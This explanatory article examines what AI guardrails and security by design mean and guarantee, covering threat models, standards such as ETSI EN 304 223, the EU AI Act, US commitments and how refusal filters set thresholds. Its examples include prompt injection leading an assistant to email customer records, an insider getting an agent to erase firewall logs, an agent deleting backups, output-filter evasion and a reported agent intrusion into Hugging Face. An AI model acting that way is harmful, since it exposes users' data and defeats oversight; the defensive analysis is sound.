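# Guardrails and security by design in AI systems: what they mean in practice and what they guarantee

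## What do the two terms mean, and what would count as a guarantee?

A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that limits what an AI system outputs or does. Some guardrails are weak, such as a one-sentence instruction to the system, and others are strong, such as a program that blocks a payment. Security by design means building protection into a system's structure and default settings from the start, with the maker responsible for the result. It mostly concerns what the system can access, regardless of what it writes.

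### The system, and where safeguards can sit

Many current AI products run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. They run it over an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nobody can tell from the parameters what the model will do with a new input, and this causes many of the problems with safeguards.

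A prompt is the text a model receives. In a finished product, the company running the product writes one part, the system prompt, which sets the model's tone and rules. The user writes another part, and the software may fetch the rest from documents, emails or web pages. Markers in the text show where each part came from, but they work only as far as training has taught the model to act on them.

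An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. The model writes a request, such as to look up an order. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next request. This loop runs until the task ends or somebody stops it.

Makers and operators can put safeguards in at least seven places:

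| Place | What a safeguard does there |
|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out material that the model should not learn, such as customer records |
| Model | Trains the model to decline certain requests |
| Input | Filters what the user or a web page sends, before the model reads it |
| Output | Filters what the model writes, before the user sees it |
| Tools | Limits which actions the model can request, and on whose behalf |
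| Infrastructure | Runs the system in isolation, with no route to other machines |
| Account | Checks who the user is, caps how much they can ask, shuts out abusers |

Limits on tools, infrastructure and accounts are usually ordinary software, which applies the same rule whatever the model writes. A model's refusals are learned behavior, so they can fail on unfamiliar input. Filters run outside the model, but most are trained classifiers and can fail in the same way.

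### "Guardrail" and the older "guard"

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, defines guardrails as rules or limits, set in advance, that restrict what an AI system puts out and how it behaves, "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment" with ethical or operational guidance. The definition describes a mechanism and then states its aim as if the mechanism achieved it. A rule that a model breaks half the time would still count as a guardrail, and on this wording it would ensure safety. ETSI can hardly mean this literally, since it warns in the same standard that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after operators apply controls.

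Practitioners often mean something narrower. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* describes guardrails as filters around a model: lists of blocked words, detectors for abuse, and limits on what users may ask. It is an opinion piece by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who all work for the vendor Luminos.AI. A restriction on database permissions is a guardrail in ETSI's usage but not in theirs. So a company that says its product "has guardrails" has told a buyer very little about which protections are in place.

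The term "guardrails" presumably comes from the roadside barrier. It was in official use by late 2023, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, asked providers for "effective guardrails around model outputs" where necessary. Nvidia already had a product called NeMo-Guardrails that year.

Computer security has used a similar word, "guard", since the late 1970s, with a stricter meaning. A guard is a device that sits between two networks of different secrecy and passes only the messages that meet set rules. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes one that let people on a SECRET network exchange email with people on an unclassified one. A message went from ordinary mail software to a set of filters and, if they accepted it, on to a separate copy of the mail software on the other side. Depending on the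 site's policy, the filters checked the sender's and recipients' addresses, the types of attachment, a digital signature, or a line in which the author stated the message's classification. The guard ran on a trusted base system called LOCK, which stopped every program from reading or writing anything that the security policy did not specifically allow. Neither copy of the mail software had permission to read messages across the boundary, so a bug in it could lose a message but could not carry one around the filters.

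The formal analysis of this device supported only the claim that a message crosses if and only if the filters in force accept it. Smith described the aim as ensuring that the tests always run, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be". If an author types the wrong classification, the message can pass a filter that reads only the typed line, and the formal result still holds. Smith acknowledges this limitation. Formal assurance shows that a system preserves a specific property, and here it did not cover the availability of the service or whether a recipient needed to know what the message contained.

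Guards now belong to a wider family called cross domain solutions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking every flow by default, passing only data known to be good, and designing the system to fail in a controlled way, so that the loss of one component does not expose the protected network. It also recommends a thorough technical assessment before anyone relies on the system. It does not promise that even an assessed system will stop every leak, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data. A device that handles complex material can only limit how much hidden data gets through, and a filter for forbidden words will not by itself stop someone who leaks on purpose.

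An AI output filter has to handle free prose, which offers many ways to hide things. ETSI's definition of a guardrail does not require evidence that the filter works under attack, or even that it always runs, though such evidence was the reason people bought guards.

### Security by design, from 1975 to 2023

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how a shared computer can limit each user to the information they are allowed to see and change. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, three of which matter most for AI.

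Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule allows it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. The argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an entry is missing from a list of permissions, the system turns away somebody with a right to enter, who will notice, whereas an entry missing from a list of prohibitions can let somebody in for years without anyone noticing in normal use. A filter that looks for forbidden content works like a list of prohibitions, so its misses tend to go unnoticed too.

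Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The check depends on correctly identifying who is making the request, which is difficult when a model reads its user's words and a stranger's web page in the same prompt. Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage an error can do but does not prevent errors.

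Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as lessons of experience, because no complete method existed for building a large general-purpose system without flaws. Exercises in breaking into such systems had all shown that users could get at information they had no right to. Preventing all unauthorised use is "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that a system meets it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

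The 2023 guidance has a different emphasis. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it on April 13, 2023, with the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries, according to CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023). NCSC-NZ's copy, *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*, defines secure-by-design products as those "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The definition leaves open how much protection is reasonable.

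A longer edition, published in October 2023 and reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, extends the guidance to makers of AI software and models. Under its three principles, manufacturers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be transparent and accountable, and organise their leadership around these goals. The related term "secure by default" means that products arrive with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. The agencies concede that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities".

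A month later the NCSC guidelines, which CISA said 23 cybersecurity organisations backed, applied the same thinking to the AI supply chain. Users, including companies that build on someone else's model, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge a component's risks, so its provider should take responsibility for security outcomes further down the chain. Officials are still working out how to put security by design into practice. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, released version 1.0 of its *Secure By Design and Default Playbook* (2026) only this July.

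The 1975 principles described how a mechanism decides who gets access, while the headline principles of 2023 described what a company owes its customers. This change makes sense as policy because customers cannot redesign a product after buying it, but it leaves "secure by design" with two meanings. A vendor who uses the phrase may mean that the system's structure rules out some harm, or that the firm took security seriously while building it. Taking security seriously is good practice, but it cannot establish that a given harm is impossible.

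### Three threat models

Whether a safeguard works depends on what it has to protect against. A threat model is a description of who might attack, how, with what resources and for what purpose. For AI systems there are three broad cases. The last has no attacker, so it fits this definition only loosely.

Sometimes the adversary is an otherwise legitimate user, which was already the biggest complication for the shared computers of 1975. With language models, the typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or revealing somebody else's bank details.

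Sometimes the attack comes from material the system reads, and the user has done nothing wrong. An outsider plants text in a web page or an email, and the system reads it during a task and follows it as if it were an instruction. The attacker may have no account with the company. The NCSC's guidelines call this prompt injection, while ETSI uses the term indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from hostile text typed by the user.

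An AI system can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, as when an agent told to free up disk space deletes the backups. The agencies' definition of secure by design, which refers to "malicious cyber actors", does not clearly cover this case. "Confinement", a term from older security work, fits it well. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information, so the program itself is under suspicion. The NCSC guidelines also tell providers to consider what happens if an AI component misbehaves, and to restrict the actions it can trigger, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary.

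A safeguard that works well in one of these cases can be useless in another. Closing accounts may discourage a user who misuses the system, but it does not affect an attacker who plants instructions in a web page. Training a model to decline harmful requests helps when the request looks harmful, but a planted instruction to forward an email looks like office work. Least privilege is unusual because it helps against all three. An agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, whoever or whatever prompted the attempt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says of guards that the source of a threat is unlikely to matter in the end, so designers should prepare for every kind of actor.

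### Four strengths of claim

Strictly, a guarantee is a claim that something cannot happen under stated assumptions. Most claims about AI safeguards are weaker. From weakest to strongest, a safeguard's success can be expected, assured by a process, measured as a rate, or proved under assumptions. The evidence differs in kind as well as strength, and a company may have all four kinds for different parts of one product.

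A shop's customer-service assistant, for example, might be an AI agent with a tool that looks up orders in a database, and it must not reveal other customers' data. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar case, an airline booking system in which a reservation agent could make and cancel bookings for people whose names he could supply, but the airline might not let him print the passenger list.

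Suppose the shop instructs the assistant, in its system prompt, to discuss only the account of the person it is talking to. Staff test it with a few trick questions, it refuses to answer them, and the shop goes live. Staff now expect the data to stay private, and they may be right, but they have almost no evidence about inputs they didn't try. Without further evidence, ETSI's "ensuring safety" is only as strong a claim as this expectation.

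Adding an output filter provides limited protection. Burt and colleagues note that an answer can reveal one user's confidential information to another without containing anything a guardrail would flag. To catch a leaked street address, for example, the filter would need information about whose address it is and who is asking.

Suppose the shop draws up a threat model, hires outside testers, logs every change to the system prompt and makes a director sign off the release. It can then claim that a process assures the assistant's behaviour. The evidence for this claim is about how people worked, which matters because careless work causes leaks. Smith's mail guard is an honest example. The contract imposed a methodology for trusted software, of which 438 requirements applied, and a review found that the team could not feasibly meet about 35 of them (8 percent) to the letter. The team analysed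 and recorded the risk of each exception, then submitted the list for approval. A reader can learn a lot from this about the builders' care, but not how often a secret gets out. Much of the 2023 guidance supports this kind of claim when a company follows it.

A measured claim is based on counting test results. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to extract another customer's data and none succeeds (the figures are invented). If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that the attack success rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

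That is useful, but it is not zero. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, somebody who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting through at least once. This calculation assumes that every attempt has an equal and independent chance of success, which makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker modifies attempts that nearly worked. A measured rate means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted (attempts, or kinds of forbidden request) and how hard they tried.

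A proof needs a different structure, such as one in which the lookup tool no longer accepts a customer number from the model. The login system identifies the customer to the database, which returns only that customer's records. The property to prove is that, for every request the model might write, the tool's answer contains only the logged-in customer's records. Because the property covers every possible request, the model's unpredictability no longer matters. If the property holds and the model has no other source of customer data, a jailbreak cannot extract another customer's record, because that record never enters the prompt.

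The structure makes such a proof possible, but someone still has to carry it out, and its assumptions may be false. The login must identify the right person, which it fails to do if someone uses a stolen password. The database must check every request, including those made during maintenance, and must not reuse stored answers from an earlier session. If the shop trained the model on old service transcripts, its parameters may contain other people's details. Adding a tool that reports averages may also expose individuals, since people can sometimes work out private facts from statistics without seeing the data. And if a clerk typed a neighbour's phone number into the notes on this account, the database will release that number without violating the theorem.

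The proof also covers only the threat it was written for, a customer who tries to get other people's records. If the assistant can also read and send email, a dishonest customer could plant an instruction in a message to an honest one. When the honest customer asks the assistant to deal with the message, the assistant follows the instruction, looks up the honest customer's own records, which it is allowed to do, and emails them to the attacker. The lookup tool never broke its rule, so to stop this leak the shop needs a separate restriction on where the assistant can send data, and a separate argument that the restriction holds.

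## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Plenty of official text covers what the shop with the customer-service assistant ought to do. An outcome duty would forbid the assistant to show one customer another's records, and the shop would breach it whenever that happened, however careful its staff were. A process duty would require the shop to test for such leaks before launch, and skipping the test would be a breach even if nothing ever leaked. A document duty would require a written account of what the tests found, and the shop would breach it if that account were missing or false.

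Most official rules on AI security concern processes and documents. Where they name an outcome, a word such as "appropriate" usually softens it.

### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its thirteen principles cover five phases of a system's life: secure design (principles 1 to 4), secure development (5 to 9), secure deployment (10), secure maintenance (11 and 12) and secure end of life (13). Each principle contains numbered provisions, mostly for developers, who create or adapt a model, or system operators, who run it in a product. The shop is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapted the model itself.

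In each provision, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company has to meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can decline and still conform. For example, system operators are required to log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended. Developers are required to test the security of everything they release, but hiring independent testers is only recommended.

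Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring an outcome. Developers and operators "shall ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failure. On a literal reading, a single successful jailbreak would show that a system had not met this requirement. But the provision does not set an acceptable attack success rate or describe the attacker, so an assessor working from the text alone can do little more than examine how the company designed the system, which turns the requirement into a duty to follow a process.

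Provision 5.1.3-1.3 imposes a loose process duty. It requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An operator that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore do less than a cautious one and still conform.

ETSI defines a guardrail as something that ensures safety, but only one provision, 5.2.4-1.1, mentions guardrails by name. Under that provision, developers should include security-relevant information in their documentation, and ETSI lists guardrails as part of that information, along with the system's limitations and retention time. No provision requires anyone to have a guardrail under that name.

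A few provisions are more concrete. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires that non-public training data be present only in the training and development environments. An assessor can check both by inspecting how the system is set up, without predicting what the model will write. These are limited outcome duties, because they govern permissions and the location of data but not whether anyone is harmed. They are also the closest the standard comes to security by design in the structural sense.

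EN 304 223 is a standard, not a law, so a company has to follow it only if it has promised to, for instance in a contract, or if a law requires it to.

### The joint guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has even less legal force. It contains only recommendations, and the six agencies that wrote it, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, disclaim liability for any loss from relying on it. According to NCSC-NZ, one of the six, it was published on May 1, 2026.

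Its advice is nevertheless blunter than ETSI's. It says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices and evaluation methods mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The document opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations are presumably already using them for riskier tasks than it advises.

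Most of the recommended practices are processes, such as threat modelling, red-teaming and phased deployment. Some are documents, such as a policy that defines who is legally accountable for the agent, and a few specify how the system should be structured. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Two of the recommendations would help here. One is to isolate agents so that they have no write access to logs, which anyone can verify. The other is to hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, but its effectiveness depends on the reviewer.

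The guidance also has a list headed "Guardrails and constraints", whose items vary widely in strength. They include written "do-not-do" rules, deny lists, machine-learning filters, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override". The last item could mean software outside the model or a sentence in the system prompt, and the recommendation does not specify which.

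### The EU: Article 15, a new ban and a code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law. The current text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve and maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. They must also be resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

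Article 15 is more ambitious than the ETSI standard because all of these duties concern outcomes. It also covers harm without an attacker, which the 2023 definition of secure by design did not clearly do. But it sets no number for any of the levels it requires. It leaves the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks, and it limits the security measures to those appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" plainly covers a stranger who plants instructions in a web page, but it is less clear whether it covers a customer who logs in normally and then jailbreaks the assistant.

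In practice, firms may meet these outcome duties largely with paperwork. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the Article into yes-or-no checks. One is whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented, and another is whether somebody has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A report full of bad results would pass the second check as worded. The guide has no legal authority, but a compliance department with a vague outcome to meet will probably write a similar list. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, the parallel provision for general-purpose models.

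Article 15 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, credit and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports, from the law's recitals, that the date moved because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

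The same law added a ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, that comes closer than anything else in the Act to a legal duty to have working guardrails. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company that supplies such a system breaks the law if producing the material is the system's purpose. It also breaks the law if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" it and correct reported misuse. A system is not in breach just because it can produce the material.

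The recitals soften "reliably prevent" into something less than a guarantee. Adequate measures are those that reflect the state of the art and that prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce the likelihood" of it. Examples include refusal training and output filtering. Compliance therefore depends on measured rates, but nobody has said what rate is sufficient. Draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

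For the largest general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A provider writes a Safety and Security Framework that defines how much risk is acceptable, assesses its models against that level and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. One commitment does specify an outcome, which is that safeguards must be robust enough under attack to keep risk at the level the provider itself has defined as acceptable.

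Commitment 8 covers who inside the company answers for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe the allocation in its Framework, give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Companies in other dangerous industries do similar things, with good reason. But none of these requirements depends on how often a model's refusals fail, and the main practical product of the Commission's report is a checklist.

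The Act gives the code stronger backing than the ETSI standard has. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. Shortly before that date, OpenAI explained how its existing safety work lined up with the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The AI Office began by sending providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). If the Office uses its power to test models directly, its oversight could become closer to outcome regulation.

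### The United States: an accord and state laws

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers may decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). Three months later the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviews applied any standard. The advocacy group ARI (2026) issued a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework.

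On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document under which each company sets up four layers of controls: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and a board committee that receives the reports. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

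Nearly all of this concerns process. The exception is the first layer, whose controls are supposed to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, that is a promise about outcomes, which is remarkable given that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face two months earlier. The follow-up has been more modest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

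It isn't clear what the auditors will measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that have little in common. There is no penalty for failing an audit, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

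A company that publicly promises controls and doesn't build them might face a deception claim, even though the promise was voluntary. Such a claim would penalize the company for the false statement and only indirectly for the weak control. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

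State legislatures have passed binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, is similar, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

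Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks lets a state enforce their promises. It also gives them a reason to be vague, because promising specific tests with specific pass marks carries more legal risk than promising to "consider appropriate evaluations".

### "Guardrails" in politics

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came much closer to an outcome duty, because it would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing in his veto message that "proactive guardrails should be implemented". By "guardrails" he meant rules for companies, different from those in the bill, and clearly not output filters.

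In ordinary political use, a guardrail can be any rule on AI. Australia's government officially adopted this usage in 2024 with its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which has ten "guardrails". The first is for an organisation to set up and publish an accountability process, which an engineer would call governance.

"Guardrails" can mean legal obligations on a company or technical controls on a model, and people can confuse the two. Suppose a legislator at a hearing asks an executive whether the company's new model has guardrails. The legislator wants to know whether anything binds the company, but the executive says yes because a classifier reads the model's outputs. The public record now contains an assurance that the legislator and the executive understand differently. Similarly, a politician who campaigns against guardrails usually wants fewer legal burdens on industry and may have no objection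 to a model that declines to help with a nerve agent. An engineer who hears "remove the guardrails" may think the politician wants to remove that refusal.

The two meanings also require different evidence. The statute book is enough to show that a law exists, but to show that a filter works, somebody has to attack it. If a bill requires "guardrails" without defining them, a company can offer a policy or the name of a responsible officer, which shows that a rule or role exists but not that a filter works.

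### For and against process duties

Legislators have good reasons to require developers to follow a process rather than guarantee an outcome, because nobody can yet certify the outcome. The six agencies that issued the May guidance write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Saltzer and Schroeder gave a similar warning about shared computers in 1975. A law that made every successful jailbreak an offence could put most makers of language models in breach at once, leaving officials to choose whom to punish.

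Techniques also change faster than statutes. A law that required a particular filter would soon require an obsolete one, but a duty to assess threats and test against them stays useful when the threats change. An authority can enforce such a duty before anyone is hurt. After an incident, investigators can use the logs and test reports to work out what happened and who decided what.

The case against process duties is that a company can meet them and still be insecure. Suppose the shop trains its staff, draws up a threat model and tests its assistant, and finds that one attempt in fifty extracts another customer's address (an invented figure). The proper fix would be to rebuild the lookup tool. The shop decides that this costs too much given its risk tolerance, so it adds a cheap filter, records the remaining weakness, warns its users and launches. These steps meet a series of process duties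 in the ETSI standard. An assessor could object that the assistant does not withstand attacks, but the standard sets no numerical threshold to cite. The assessor could also object that the tool's permissions are too broad, and the shop would reply that any customer might write in, so the tool needs access to every customer's record. That reply has some merit, and no provision clearly requires a design in which the login system determines whose record the tool returns.

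Process duties also leave staff less time to find flaws, because they spend some of it documenting the care they took. Managers may assume from the completed documentation that the flaws are gone.

On balance the critics are right about the present texts, but that does not make flat outcome duties workable. Rules could require more than process in two cases. Where a structural property can rule out a harm, as it can for the shop's database, rules can require that property and inspectors can check for it. Where only a failure rate is available, rules can require the company to publish it and describe who attacked the system and how hard they tried. Article 13 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. The provision will achieve little if authorities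 accept "high" as a level, but buyers will be able to compare products if authorities insist on a number and a method.

The table sets out the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Duty | Type of duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Design, test, document and monitor AI systems with attacks in mind | Mostly process; some documents; a few structural outcomes | The company, or an assessor if a customer wants one | None of its own |
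| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Keep agents to low-risk tasks and restrict their access | Recommendations, mostly process | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; declare accuracy | Qualified outcome; document | Often the provider first, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
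| EU AI Act, ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material | Have safeguards that "reliably prevent" such output where it is foreseeable | Outcome, softened in the recitals | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Write a risk framework, follow it and name who is responsible | Process and document; an outcome on the provider's own terms | AI Office | None under the code; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act |
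| White House accord | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Process, with one outcome promise | An auditor and a board committee that the company picks | None |
| California SB 53 | Publish a risk framework and follow it; report incidents | Document, and process on the developer's own terms | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a risk framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Document, and process on the developer's own terms | Attorney general and a state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

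## How do refusals and filters work, and what do they block by mistake?

Anthropic and OpenAI use both refusal training and filters for their chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, while filters run outside the model. Both safeguards let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other.

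### One request from start to finish

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning. The question is harmless, but it uses many of the same words as a request for help making the poison.

The model receives the system prompt along with the user's question. The prompt might include an instruction to treat medical questions as requests for general information. The product's operator wrote it before the user typed anything, so the operator couldn't tailor it to the question.

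An input filter checks the question before the model answers, so it has no answer to inspect. On recent Claude models, the automated checks also cover memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so a document the nurse attached could trigger a block even if her own words would not. If a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, the filter may find nothing wrong with any of them. It also can't tell from the text whether the nurse really is a nurse.

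If the question passes the input filter, the model's response depends on its refusal training. The developer collects harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and people or other models grade the model's answers against a written policy. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded answers more likely. The training can still fail when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way. The whole conversation helps the model judge the user's intent, but the model can't check whether the user is telling the truth.

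A model can also answer only part of a request. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the rate of "safe completions", which are responses that contain nothing the company's policies disallow. A model asked about a poison does well by this measure if it explains how to treat the poisoning and leaves out how to make the poison.

An output filter checks the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which updates its estimate of the danger after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the estimate is too high. The filter can't take back what the user has already read. In an early version, a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. An output filter that receives only the answer can also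 miss a harmful answer written in code words that the user's message defined.

The company can review the exchange later. A review can find a pattern that no single message shows, but it comes too late to block that answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model it launched in June 2026, for 30 days, partly to find false positives and attacks spread over many requests. It also uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI combines safety signals from several conversations, and it trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

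### From a written policy to a threshold

A filter starts as a written policy. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test it, are everyday work for security professionals but look just like an attack. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses include debugging and log analysis.

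Anthropic wants the filter to block all prohibited uses, and to block high-risk dual uses until the company has better ways to allow access only to people it trusts. The filter also blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual uses. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The developer then needs examples of both harmful and harmless text. People can label real conversations, but dangerous ones are rare and often private, so a developer may have a language model write examples instead. The developer trains a classifier on these examples, often by fine-tuning (training further) a small language model. The classifier gives any text a score, which is roughly an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful.

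Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues first set ceilings on wrongful refusals. For example, the filters could raise the wrongful refusal rate on one public collection of multi-turn chats by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any ceiling. The filters' detection rate therefore depended on how many harmless users the company was willing to turn away.

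### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented). Its filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. It blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Less than 2 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

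share of blocks that are right = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is tiny, the harmless requests so outnumber the harmful ones that even a small *f* produces most of the blocks. Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together, as in these invented settings for the same million requests:

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
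|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*d* = 99%, *f* = 3%) | 99 | 1 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |
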